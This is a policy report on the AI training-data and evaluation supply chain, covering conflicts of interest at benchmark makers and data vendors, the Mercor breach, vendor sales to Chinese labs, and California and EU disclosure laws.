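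Epoch had also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement publicly. It could have told the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many didn't know. Most believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder. Mechanize's Tamay Besiroglu, who was then at Epoch, said Epoch should have pushed harder to be open from the start.

Epoch said in a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Even without training on them, OpenAI could have used them to compare training methods or to decide what other mathematics data to buy. An OpenAI employee denied that the company had used them to guide o3's development, and the company had little time to do so. There is no evidence that OpenAI cheated, but outsiders had to take the o3 score on trust,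 and Epoch's own lead mathematician couldn't yet vouch for it.

The same reply described the holdout set as unseen by OpenAI. Epoch AI then clarified that the set wasn't finished and that OpenAI would receive the problems without the solutions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer criticised Epoch for this change. Withholding the solutions only partly protects the set, because a company that has the problems can pay mathematicians to solve them.

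Epoch promised to tell contributors and the public about funding and access, and it now does so on its benchmark pages. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Even so, a competitor's model, Anthropic's Fable 5, led the revised version when it came out in June 2026, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported.

Epoch revised the benchmark because many of its problems were wrong. It corrected 135 of the 350 and removed another 12, or 42% in total. The errors had lasted about a year and a half, and more mathematicians might have noticed them sooner if the problems had been public. But publishing a test doesn't guarantee that people will check it. SWE-bench Verified was public, and OpenAI took just as long to report its faults.

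Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* describes a different arrangement that Epoch has since tried. A grant from Schmidt Sciences supported the work, and the first version had 14 problems that no mathematician had solved. There were no known solutions to leak, and a computer program can check any solution a model finds. Epoch sells access to these checking programs but promises to offer it uniformly and never exclusively. This deals with most of what went wrong in 2024, though Epoch may still depend on labs for some of the fees. The arrangement works only where a program can recognise a correct answer that nobody knows, which rules out most legal and medical work.

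### Scale AI's work for the US government

In February 2024, Scale announced that it would help the Defense Department's AI office evaluate language models (Scale AI, 2024). A year later, the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, FedScoop reported.

Scale's powers were limited. The institute and Scale would develop tests together, in subjects that might include mathematics, reasoning and coding. Developers could volunteer to have Scale test their models and choose whether to share the results with the government. Scale said developers could also use the results to improve their models before release. A lab could therefore use the same results it shared with the government to decide what training data to buy, possibly from Scale.

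The institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By its own account in a May 2026 blog post, *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation*, Scale AI builds and runs the tests while the government provides expertise and interprets the results. Scale doesn't say in the post how many models it has tested for CAISI or how many developers shared their results. CAISI also signed agreements directly with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that month to test their models before release, according to *US government agency to safety test frontier AI models before release* (2026). It already had similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

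In a blog post, Scale AI argues that the government relies too much on developers, who control what gets tested and what the public learns. It wants outside evaluators to be the "backbone" of a new system. Scale is right about the problem, but its solution could give the job to companies that get most of their income from those same developers. Scale doesn't discuss that conflict in the post, which ends with an advertisement that reads "Ready to break through your data bottleneck?"

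### How other evaluators get money and access

Independent evaluators usually get their money from philanthropy, AI companies or both, according to Brundage and colleagues. Government institutes use public funds. The UK AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, while METR has between 21 and 50 employees.

| Evaluator | Main source of money | What it could lose by angering a lab |
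|---|---|---|
| Data vendor | Labs that buy data and tests | Data sales, testing fees and early access |
| Private or non-profit evaluator | Philanthropy and some payments from labs | Early access and any fees |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | Early access, where the lab grants it voluntarily |

Every evaluator in the table needs access to unreleased models. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that developers took part voluntarily and set most of the terms. Evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks, and often had only days. Most could send questions to a model but not examine its training data or internal workings. Developers often declined to rule out training on an evaluator's questions.

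Some access has improved since then. METR had extensive access for its October 2026 study of Anthropic, but it couldn't publish everything it found. So even an evaluator that is financially independent of a lab can need the lab's permission to do the work and publish the results. A data vendor needs the same permission and has far more money at stake.

### Standards and proposals

Bansal and Maini propose that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" listing their business with the companies they test. This would cost little and help readers see which results to treat with caution, but it wouldn't correct a biased result.

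The AI Evaluator Forum, which eight organisations founded in December 2025, none of them data vendors, has gone further with a standard called AEF-1. Brundage and colleagues write that under AEF-1, evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and their payment shouldn't depend on the results. They think the payment rule isn't enough, because an evaluator may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. A data vendor that follows the rule could also worry that an unfavourable report would put its data contracts at risk.

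Brundage and colleagues also want audit firms to keep audits strictly separate from other services and to avoid relying heavily on any one client. Other industries often limit each client to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Meta provided 12.5% of Surge's revenue in 2024, which would exceed a 10% limit but not a 15% one. AI developers provide 91% of Mercor's revenue, and if there are fewer than ten of them, at least one must provide more than 10%. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI may need a higher limit because it has so few large developers, but a higher limit would also let auditors depend more on a single client.

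Their proposal has four levels of audit. The lightest takes a few weeks, relies heavily on what the company says and requires only standard disclosures of conflicts. A data vendor with a well-separated testing team might qualify to do one. At the third level, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit, which would prevent most vendors from auditing their own customers. Several contributors to the proposal work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which would gain business if audits became common.

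The money could come from insurers, who would lose money if they underestimated a risk, or from a regulator's fund or an industry levy. Brundage and colleagues don't choose between these, because there is little evidence about how well each one works. Cost shouldn't be the obstacle. They estimate that the most demanding audits would cost several million dollars a year, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent roughly that much on computing and infrastructure every hour in the third quarter of 2026.

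An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that labs pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, beginning with their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. An evaluator would then no longer need to please the lab it was testing, but it might still hesitate to upset the labs as a group unless someone else controlled the fund.

Labs have also published guidance. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* says outside assessments can confirm a lab's findings and add expertise, but recommends them only "where appropriate". OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) covers how outsiders should test capabilities and safeguards. Labs know a lot about testing their own models, but they also benefit from deciding what counts as a good test. Governments have less of a commercial interest in that decision. The International Network for Advanced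 AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, covers outside evaluators in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

Without waiting for a new institution, two competing vendors could check for bias by having their experts grade the same anonymous answers, as GPT-4o and Claude did in Bansal and Maini's experiment. They could then publish both sets of scores along with their customer lists. If each vendor's experts consistently favored its own customers' models, readers could estimate how many points of bias to allow for.

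## What happens when a shared supplier is bought, breached or sells to rivals?

A lab can quickly stop using a supplier that a rival has bought, but it can't take back what the supplier already knows. Google and OpenAI reportedly began leaving Scale AI within days of Meta's investment in it. When hackers broke into Mercor in March 2026, Meta could pause its contracts, but that wouldn't recover any leaked data. American labs have even less control over vendors' sales to Chinese labs. These sales are generally legal, and vendors rarely disclose them.

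### What a vendor learns about a lab

An order for training data reveals what a lab wants to improve. Suppose a lab asks for 5,000 tasks on international tax, rejects any that its model passes more than 30% of the time, and sends examples in which the model applied the wrong year's rules. The vendor now knows one of the lab's priorities, roughly how good its model is at these tasks, and a specific mistake it makes. If the lab also requires that the model solve every task at least once in 128 attempts, the vendor can guess how many attempts per task the lab uses in training. Contractors who rate a model's responses also see the prompts, and the responses may come from a model the lab hasn't released.

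Vendors that work closely with a lab can learn more. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, writes that successful vendors help customers develop the systems that supply data during training. Hovde, policy director at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, thinks this can give vendors substantial information about a lab's models and the abilities it is trying to improve.

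A vendor sees only part of the work, since it doesn't normally get the model's weights or other suppliers' data. But a vendor with several large customers can compare their orders and notice, for example, that two of them have started buying the same new kind of environment.

Insiders told TIME in June 2025 that labs tend to end up with the same strategies, so secrecy gives a lab a temporary lead. A rival would therefore gain much more from seeing a lab's orders from this month than from last year.

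### Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI

On 12 June 2025, Scale announced that Meta was buying 49% of the company for $14.3 billion. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run a new "Superintelligence" unit at Meta, which also hired several other important Scale employees.

OpenAI and Google, both major customers of Scale, reportedly began to wind down their work with it. Both declined to comment to TIME but pointed the magazine to reports that they were doing so. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* cites a Reuters report that Google planned to leave because rival labs feared leaks of their strategy and technology. Hovde also names xAI as a major partner of Scale "until recently", though its departure is less well documented.

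There is no public evidence that Meta received other labs' data through Scale. Scale told TIME that its commitment to protecting customer data hadn't changed, and accused smaller competitors of spreading false claims. Those competitors did stand to gain. Turing said it had added potential contracts worth $50 million in two weeks, and the chief executive of Appen, an Australian data vendor, compared the disruption to a pipeline explosion between Russia and Europe. But labs had good reason to worry even if Scale never gave Meta any data, because Wang had run Scale since its early years and presumably remembered a lot about what its customers wanted.

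Some of Scale's business probably went to Mercor. Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $100 million in March 2025 to more than $450 million in September, and SiliconANGLE (2025) suggested that customers leaving Scale might explain part of the growth. But Mercor was already growing quickly before June, so the figures don't show how much business it took from Scale.

It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI, Google or xAI has resumed buying training data from Scale. The break didn't stop OpenAI from using Scale's public tests. OpenAI recommended Scale's SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026, though it later found faults in the benchmark.

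Even Meta reportedly bought more from Scale's competitors after the deal. Reed reports in *Why is Meta turning to Scale AI rivals Surge and Mercor?* that researchers at Meta's TBD Labs doubted the quality of Scale's data and began to rely more on Surge and Mercor. The report is thinly sourced, but it is consistent with how labs divide their orders among many vendors.

The episode is evidence that labs can switch suppliers quickly. Dagher (2026), a law and doctoral student at Yale, takes the opposite view in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, arguing that labs would lose too much accumulated know-how by leaving the leading vendors. Dagher also cites a count in which four American companies hold more than 75% of the market. The two views are partly compatible, because a lab that leaves Scale for Surge or Mercor still depends on that small group and still shares a supplier with its rivals.

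### The Mercor breach

On 30 March 2026, the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen 4 terabytes of data from Mercor. According to Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, the data allegedly included contractors' profiles and personal details, video interviews, source code and other company secrets. The hackers reportedly wanted $1 million for a copy and could sell it to more than one buyer.

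The break-in at Mercor was reportedly a supply-chain attack, in which hackers reach a company through software or services it gets from somebody else. Labs that used Mercor were therefore exposed to weaknesses at its suppliers, which the labs may never have checked.

Nobody outside the companies involved has established how much of the labs' data the hackers took, if any. The claimed size of 4 terabytes is little help, because recorded interviews take up far more space than written tasks. At one gigabyte an hour, 4,000 hours of interviews would fill all 4 terabytes, while 50,000 written tasks with rubrics, at 20 kilobytes each, would take up just one gigabyte. The stolen files could therefore be almost entirely interviews and still include many of a lab's tasks, or they could include none.

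If they did include a large share of Mercor's projects, the asking price for months of work was less than Mercor paid its contractors in a day, which Kannegieter put at more than $1.5 million.

Meta paused its contracts with Mercor within days, reportedly because it feared the breach had exposed how labs develop their models. 茄子, citing Wired, reported on 22 July that the pause was still in effect. Whether Meta has since resumed the work isn't public.

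The breach also led to class-action lawsuits over contractors' personal information. Kannegieter mentions Social Security numbers among the details at risk. A contractor could have a strong case even if the hackers got nothing useful to a competing lab.

Mercor's revenue kept growing after the breach, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still named as its main customers in July. These labs may have seen evidence that their data was safe, or decided that they needed the work too much to stop. Mercor seems to have lost far less business after the breach than Scale did after Meta's investment. Labs may have found a single theft easier to accept than a rival's permanent stake in their supplier.

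### Sales to Chinese labs

Forbes reported on 5 August 2026 that American data companies were selling to China's largest AI labs. According to *The $500M Side Door*, in the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, the vendors' sales staff went to a machine learning conference in Seoul and found Chinese labs ready to buy. Tencent had prepared a request for data on finance, cybersecurity and AI systems that improve themselves.

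Forbes put the six largest Chinese labs' spending at about $500 million a year. The figure came from two entrepreneurs in the data business, who said they got it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It is secondhand, and the entrepreneurs may benefit if the market looks large. EconoTimes notes that the estimate covers data labelling in general, with no separate figure for RL environments.

The few figures for individual vendors account for only a small part of the total. Mercor got about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese labs. That is at most about $12 million, or $49 million a year, even if all $614 million of its half-year revenue came in that quarter. AfterQuery, a smaller vendor, gets at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. Surge, Turing and others would have to account for most of the remaining $400 million.

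A Chinese estimate is lower. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) puts China's core budget for advanced training data at one to two billion yuan, or roughly $150 million to $300 million. Both estimates could be right only if the $500 million includes a lot of simpler labelling.

The table lists four vendors' reported dealings. It draws on Roko's Basilisk and EconoTimes and, for Mercor's latest position, on Куликова's Russian summary of Forbes's reporting, *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*.

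| Vendor | Reported dealings with Chinese labs | Public position |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | About 2% of second-quarter revenue; coding environments sold to Alibaba | Declined to comment in August; confirmed Chinese clients in December |
| AfterQuery | At least $50 million in recurring revenue | Does not disclose customers |
| Surge AI | Chief executive met lab executives in China; believed to have sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai | Does not disclose customers |
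| Scale AI | Walked away from a ByteDance deal in 2024 | Cited national security |

The evidence for the Alibaba sale comes from an investigation that the newsletter ChinaTalk published on 11 November. ChinaTalk named nine vendors in connection with work for Chinese labs, but the evidence and the type of work varied, and it didn't establish that all nine had sold RL environments. It also warned that environments for cybersecurity or biology could have military or other dangerous uses, though it found no proof that the reported sales covered those subjects.

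The dispute became public in early December, when the founders of two competitors, micro1 and Scale AI, criticised Mercor's sales to China. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, replied that Chinese clients provided less than 1% of revenue and denied that the company was helping anyone copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The earlier figure of 2% was for a single quarter, so the two figures may cover different periods.

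Mercor seems to want more of this business. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that the company intends to open an Asian office in 2027 and find more clients in the region, including Chinese model developers. The report cites two people with knowledge of the plan.

### How much do shared vendors help rivals catch up?

A vendor can help a lab's rivals without giving them the lab's confidential files. Roko's Basilisk describes how a company might develop its methods on custom projects for OpenAI or Anthropic, then use the same methods to make a standard dataset for several buyers. Those buyers get scoring rules that reflect long arguments about what good work looks like. According to EconoTimes, Forbes reported that ready-made data may reduce the time Chinese labs spend testing different approaches to training.

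Kourabi and Patel, who make the strongest claim about a particular vendor, believe that Surge's environments "played a huge part" in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. They haven't published a comparison with versions trained without those environments. If they're right, the improvement hadn't extended very far into consulting, banking and legal work by early 2026, when GLM-4.6 passed only 3.8% of Mercor's tasks in those fields.

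Split equally among the six labs, $500 million a year would give each about $83 million, enough to buy more than 40,000 tasks at $2,000 each. Mercor raised an open model's score by 11 points with fewer than 2,000 tasks. Each additional task would help less, but 40,000 varied tasks could plausibly improve a model at many kinds of work.

American labs spend far more, however. Garrett Lord, the chief executive of Handshake, told TIME in 2025 that each leading AI company spent around $1 billion a year on human data, about twelve times the average for the six Chinese labs. Yet Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in 2026. Shared datasets may have let Chinese labs catch up cheaply, or vendor data may matter less than either side of the argument assumes.

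Many Chinese researchers seem to prefer data they make themselves. Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, visited several Chinese labs in spring 2026 and found that they tended to build their RL data instead of buying it, as bayesiansapien recounts in *Lambert* (2026). According to tomwong001 in *The data industry is still immature*, they do this because what vendors offer is relatively poor. Researchers spend a lot of time building environments by hand, and ByteDance and Alibaba have their own labelling teams.

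That may be changing, at least at the largest companies. Z Finance's *中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (2026) reports that over the past year and a half ByteDance has moved from using its own data and basic in-house labelling to making large, expensive purchases from outside. Lambert's account of his visits and Forbes's reporting could both be accurate if some labs build most of their environments and others buy heavily.

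Chinese vendors are still a less consistent alternative to American ones. Huxiu describes five-million-yuan orders passing through layers of subcontractors until the price per item fell to between 1.5 and 3 yuan. Workers labelled the first 5% carefully and padded out the rest. A Chinese lab with that experience would have good reason to pay more for an American vendor.

Rivals can also learn from each other's models directly through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of a stronger one. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reports that the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. If the accusation is true, Moonshot could have acquired some of Claude's abilities without buying anything from Anthropic's suppliers.

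Computing power may also limit Chinese labs more than data does. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* describes computing power as arguably the most important factor in AI progress. Palazzolo's *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* calls data vendors important but "not absolutely crucial" and notes that AI companies have cut their spending on them from time to time.

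Shared vendors probably save a follower some months of work on particular skills. There is no good evidence that they determine which country or company leads. They are likely to help most when a lab has plenty of computing power but little access to experts, such as a Chinese developer that wants to train a model in American corporate law.

### Better security

Labs can limit what a vendor learns by withholding the purpose of a task, keeping contractors' work on the labs' own systems, dividing a project among several suppliers, and requiring vendors to delete prompts and model responses when a project ends. But a vendor that doesn't know why a lab wants a task will write a worse one, and using several suppliers makes supervision harder.

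Security standards would also have to cover the vendors' own suppliers, since the hackers apparently reached Mercor through one. Large vendors can afford this, but an environment startup with fewer than 20 employees may not be able to. Strict standards could therefore push more business towards a few large vendors and make each one a more valuable target. Standards also do little to stop people from taking what they know to a rival. A vendor's contractors can remember a task they wrote, and TIME reported that several Scale employees signed contracts with two rival vendors within a week of Meta's deal.

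Kannegieter wants the US government to help protect important vendors, arguing that companies will invest less in expert data if others can steal it. The government could share intelligence about threats, test vendors' security and support them after an attack. The National Security Agency already offers cybersecurity services to defence contractors, and the FBI offers some companies assessments of their weaknesses.

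This would be fairly cheap and wouldn't require a new trade rule. But the government might spend public money to stop Chinese labs from stealing data that a vendor could legally sell them. It could help only vendors that agree to limit those sales, and it already has some influence as a customer. Surge has listed the US Army and Air Force as clients, and Mercor told its staff in July 2026 that it had won a federal contract.

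### Limits on foreign investment and exports

The US government doesn't appear to have publicly responded to the data sales. It has focused mostly on chips, distillation and American companies' use of Chinese models. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a set of export-control bills, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026), and access to chips such as Nvidia's was a central concern. The committee acted before Forbes published its investigation. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a 2025 bill from Senator Josh Hawley, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which might be broad enough to affect data vendors.

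Hovde recommended in 2025 that the US government first watch who invests in data vendors. Foreign investors in American vendors would have to notify CFIUS, the committee that reviews such deals for security risks. The Commerce Department could also stop American developers from using vendors controlled by a foreign competitor, because those vendors might steal secrets or deliberately supply faulty data.

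These measures wouldn't stop an American vendor from selling to Alibaba. Hovde is cautious about blocking sales in general, because American vendors that lose foreign customers could lose the global market to Chinese ones. Hovde suggests the Commerce Department look at whether some datasets contain technology that export rules already cover, and whether vendors' software needs new controls.

Dagher proposes a much broader limit. The Justice Department already restricts bulk sales of Americans' personal data to China, but its rule excludes data that doesn't relate to an individual, such as most RL environments. Under Dagher's plan, the president would declare the supply of AI development services to China a national emergency, and the department would extend the rule. Vendors couldn't sell to Chinese developers on an official list. Before selling to anyone else, they would have to find out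 who owned the customer and what it planned to train.

The proposal covers data made as a service to a customer's specifications and exempts anything publicly available. Dagher designed it this way because American law protects published information, and a general ban on exporting datasets might fail in court. But Chinese labs reportedly buy ready-made datasets as well as custom ones. Regulators would need to define the service carefully, or a vendor could make a dataset first and argue that no customer had specified it.

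Files are much easier to smuggle than chips, but Dagher thinks enforcement is practical because vendors have only a few well-known customers. Existing law also offers whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties in some sanctions cases, which could appeal to a vendor's many contractors. These are good reasons to expect large American vendors to obey a US rule. They are less convincing when a buyer uses an intermediary, and the rule might not cover a foreign supplier such as Appen, which also serves Chinese developers.

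Sean Cai told Forbes that export limits would harm open-source AI in the United States, because only the two or three richest labs could afford their own networks of experts. Presumably he means that vendors with fewer customers would produce fewer shared datasets or charge more for them. Losing 1% or 2% of its revenue shouldn't make Mercor do either, but AfterQuery and other vendors that depend more on Chinese customers might have to cut back.

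China could also replace some of what it lost. Investors are already funding Chinese vendors such as UniPat, which was reportedly raising about $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation in September 2026. Limits on American sales would give these companies more customers, although the padded orders Huxiu describes suggest they would need time to match American quality.

Beijing is also considering limits. Dagher says China's commerce ministry has consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) about keeping important training data in the country. Roko's Basilisk treats this restriction as already decided, but Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reported in July that officials had not yet made any decisions in the wider talks, which also cover foreign access to Chinese models.

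Dagher's proposal also wouldn't stop an American vendor from publishing a model it had improved. Mercor has already done this with Alibaba's Qwen, so Alibaba can download the results of Mercor's training for free.

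## What can outsiders find out, and what would better disclosure require?

Outsiders can find out roughly what kinds of data a lab uses and sometimes who tested a model for risks. They usually can't find out which vendors supplied the data, what the lab asked them for or how much it paid. No law in California or the European Union clearly requires a lab to publish its vendors' names. Most public knowledge of the trade comes from journalists, leaks, job advertisements and the vendors' own marketing.

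### What the labs' own documents contain

Labs usually release a model with a system card or model card, which covers the model's abilities and risks and briefly describes its training. Anthropic's card for Claude 4, from May 2025, lists data from labelling services and paid contractors. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, mentions information from third-party partners and "human trainers". Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro mentions human preference data and examples of tool use. None of these training descriptions names a vendor, includes the raters' instructions or shows how much of the data came from outside the lab.

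*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is based on a much more thorough search. It scores AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Twelve of the questions are about how a developer acquires data, and three of those relate closely to data vendors. They cover the five largest sources of new human-made data, the instructions given to the people who made it, and those people's pay, location and protections.

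| | Anthropic (Claude 4) | OpenAI (o3) | Google (Gemini 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score out of 100 | 46 | 35 | 41 |
| Acquiring data (12 questions) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Size and contents of the data (5 questions) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Capabilities (4 questions) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names outside risk evaluators | Yes | Yes | No |

The middle three rows convert the index's percentages into points. The paper lists Anthropic's total as 43 in one place, but 46 fits its other figures. OpenAI satisfied only one question about acquiring data, so it satisfied at most one of the three about human-made data.

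The index's four questions on capabilities ask whether a developer lists the abilities it specifically worked on in post-training, publishes test results, releases enough code and prompts for others to repeat the tests, and reports how far its training data overlaps with the tests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each received a single point, which must be for publishing test results, since every developer in the index except Midjourney did so. So none of the three published a satisfactory list of the abilities it had targeted, although seven other developers did.

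No developer reported how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Readers who saw a high score on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 therefore had no official figure for how many of the problems were in the model's training data.

The index has some limits as evidence. It covers models from the first half of 2025. Anthropic didn't submit a report, so the researchers prepared one from public documents and Anthropic commented on it. Reports that companies wrote themselves scored about twice as high on average as those the researchers prepared, partly because the companies used them to reveal new information. The index also generally awards a point when a developer clearly explains that a contract forbids it from answering, so a lab can earn the point without telling the public anything about a vendor.

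The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Some of that drop comes from changes to the index, which has 55 new questions and covers a different group of companies. But Wan and colleagues also found cases where a company had stopped disclosing something. Meta, for example, disclosed its instructions for creating data in 2024 but not for Llama 4.

IBM scored 95 and passed every question about the resources used to build its model, including those about data, so full disclosure is evidently possible for a company that wants it. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may care where a model's data came from, and it has less to lose from disclosure than a lab trying to build the most capable model. The Stanford centre that hosts the index has partnerships with IBM and Google, and says they didn't affect the scores.

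### What the law requires

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The law defines training to include fine-tuning and testing, so it covers the later stages of development, where labs use most of what vendors sell. The summary must include the "sources or owners" of the datasets and whether the developer bought or licensed them. If a vendor owns a dataset, a lab might have to name the vendor. But the law requires only a high-level summary, and a lab could argue that a description such as "tasks written by experts at commercial suppliers" is enough.

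A law about datasets doesn't clearly cover RL environments, because the model produces its own training data by attempting the tasks. A lab could describe an environment it bought as software, even though the environment affects what the model learns as much as a file of example answers would.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces some of the law's vagueness to lobbying. An early version of the bill required "a description" of the datasets. After opponents objected that this could expose trade secrets, legislators changed the requirement to a summary and let developers give the number of data points as a general range. xAI challenged the law in federal court in 2025.

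AB 2013 doesn't assign enforcement to any agency. California's attorney general could probably sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. That maximum is slightly more than labs commonly pay for one training task, although a court might find many violations in one case. A private person who sued would have to show that the missing disclosure itself caused them a financial loss, and could win a court order or restitution but not the penalty.

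The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training and to keep more detailed technical documentation for regulators. Both requirements took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

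The Commission's July 2025 template for the public summary requires much more detail about websites than about vendors, probably because copyright was a major concern. Developers have to list the internet domains from which they took the most material, but they can describe private datasets from third parties in general terms unless the dataset is already publicly known. The technical documentation must be more detailed, covering where the data came from and how the developer obtained and selected it. The EU's AI Office can ask to see this documentation and could learn vendors' names from it, but the public has no such access.

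California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a frontier model, and to state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They don't have to name the evaluators or disclose what else they buy from them. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law wouldn't normally cover a vendor's benchmark of legal or accounting skill, because it is unrelated to catastrophic risk.

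SB 53 also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with fewer. If Anthropic counts operations the way the law does, SB 53 doesn't require it to publish these reports for most of its recent models.

| Rule | Must a lab publish a data vendor's name? | Must it give the name to a regulator? |
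|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | Unclear | No |
| EU public summary | Usually not | No |
| EU technical documentation | No | Possibly, if the AI Office asks |
| California SB 53 | No | No |

### Why a disclosure law can fail

Shen and colleagues identify three gaps between what transparency laws are meant to achieve and what they do achieve. A specification gap exists when the information a law requires doesn't serve the law's purpose. An enforcement gap exists when nobody can check companies' answers or force companies to comply. An impact gap exists when accurate information is available but doesn't change what anyone does.

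Vendors are a clear example of the specification gap. Shen and colleagues list many facts that a developer could disclose about its data, and note which ones AB 2013, the EU's AI Act or European privacy law already covers. They cite legal requirements to disclose how and when a developer collected its data and whether it had a licence, but cite none for the vendors it used, its contracts with them, or details of the workers who made the data.

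Even a law that required all three might not let a reader find out whether a high score on a legal benchmark reflects training on the test, because a lab's statement that it filtered out test questions is hard to verify. Shen and colleagues suggest a stronger measure, a service that tells people whether a particular text is in the training data. No current law requires such a service.

But if the benchmark's maker also sold the lab 5,000 legal tasks in the same format, such a service could truthfully report that none of the test questions were in the training data. The lab would still have an advantage, which outsiders would be unlikely to suspect unless they knew about the sale.

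Shen and colleagues illustrate the enforcement gap with American food labels, which many advocates of AI transparency treat as a model. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration tested a random sample of products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped this kind of random testing, and from 1998 to 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

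Checking a lab's account of its suppliers would be harder, because nobody can tell from a model's answers who wrote its training tasks or what they earned. Shen and colleagues expect that regulators may have to rely on complaints from workers and vendors who know a statement is false.

Competitors might also help. Under American law, a company can sue a rival whose deceptive labels harm its business, as the juice maker POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola. Data vendors already watch each other closely, and two founders publicly criticised Mercor's sales to China in December 2026. Such complaints could alert a regulator, who would have to remember that the founders gain from a competitor's trouble.

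The impact gap could remain even with perfect enforcement. Most chatbot users will never read a list of suppliers, and if every large lab buys from the same few vendors, a user who dislikes one of them can't avoid it by switching chatbots. Companies can also comply in an unhelpful way. After the United States began requiring labels to declare sesame, more products listed it, because a company is less likely to face a penalty for declaring too much than too little. A lab could likewise publish an accurate alphabetical list of 30 vendors that didn't show which ones mattered.

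Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosures mainly for journalists, academics and non-profits, who can turn them into something the public can use. They also recommend a standard format and a single website where every company files its information. AB 2013 provides neither, so researchers have to find and compare documents that each company has organised in its own way.

### A public map of the AI supply chain

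Researchers can discover some relationships without new laws. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes a public database of links between about 9,700 organisations, which the researchers compiled from more than 13,000 news articles, press releases, company blogs and other pages and published in November 2026.

A program starts with 36 developers and other companies that provide AI models, and searches Google for each one's partnerships, deals, investments and licences, one month at a time from November 2022. A language model then reads every page the program can open and records who supplies, funds, owns or works with whom. Each record links to its source so that users can check it. Cen and colleagues checked 50 records by hand and confirmed every detail they examined in 45. Of the other five, four had sources that were no longer available or couldn't be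 checked, and one described an established relationship as only proposed.

The map links Scale AI to Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and briefly describes the data work for each. The Google link is based on an article from 10 June 2025, two days before Scale announced Meta's investment. Google reportedly began leaving Scale soon afterwards. The map lists the relationship as established because it records each relationship's status at the time of the source document, so users have to look for later news to learn that it may have ended.

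The map is much less useful for judging how concentrated the data market is. Its data section covers 559 companies. Cen and colleagues measured concentration by adding up the square of each company's share of the recorded relationships, and got 0.026, the same score as a market with 38 equal companies. But according to a count Dagher cites, four American vendors hold more than 75% of the market. If they split 75% equally, they alone would contribute 4 × 0.1875², or 0.14, the score of a market with about seven equal companies.

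The two figures measure different things. The map includes customers as well as suppliers and counts publicly reported relationships, so a small partnership counts as much as a $100 million contract. Cen and colleagues expect that shares based on revenue would show more concentration.

The starting list also affects the result, because it contains no data vendors. Cen and colleagues sorted the companies in the data section into clusters of closely linked organisations, then ranked each company by how many organisations it links to outside its cluster. The top ten, including Google, OpenAI and Snowflake, were all on the starting list. Surge or Mercor might have ranked much higher if the program had searched for them directly.

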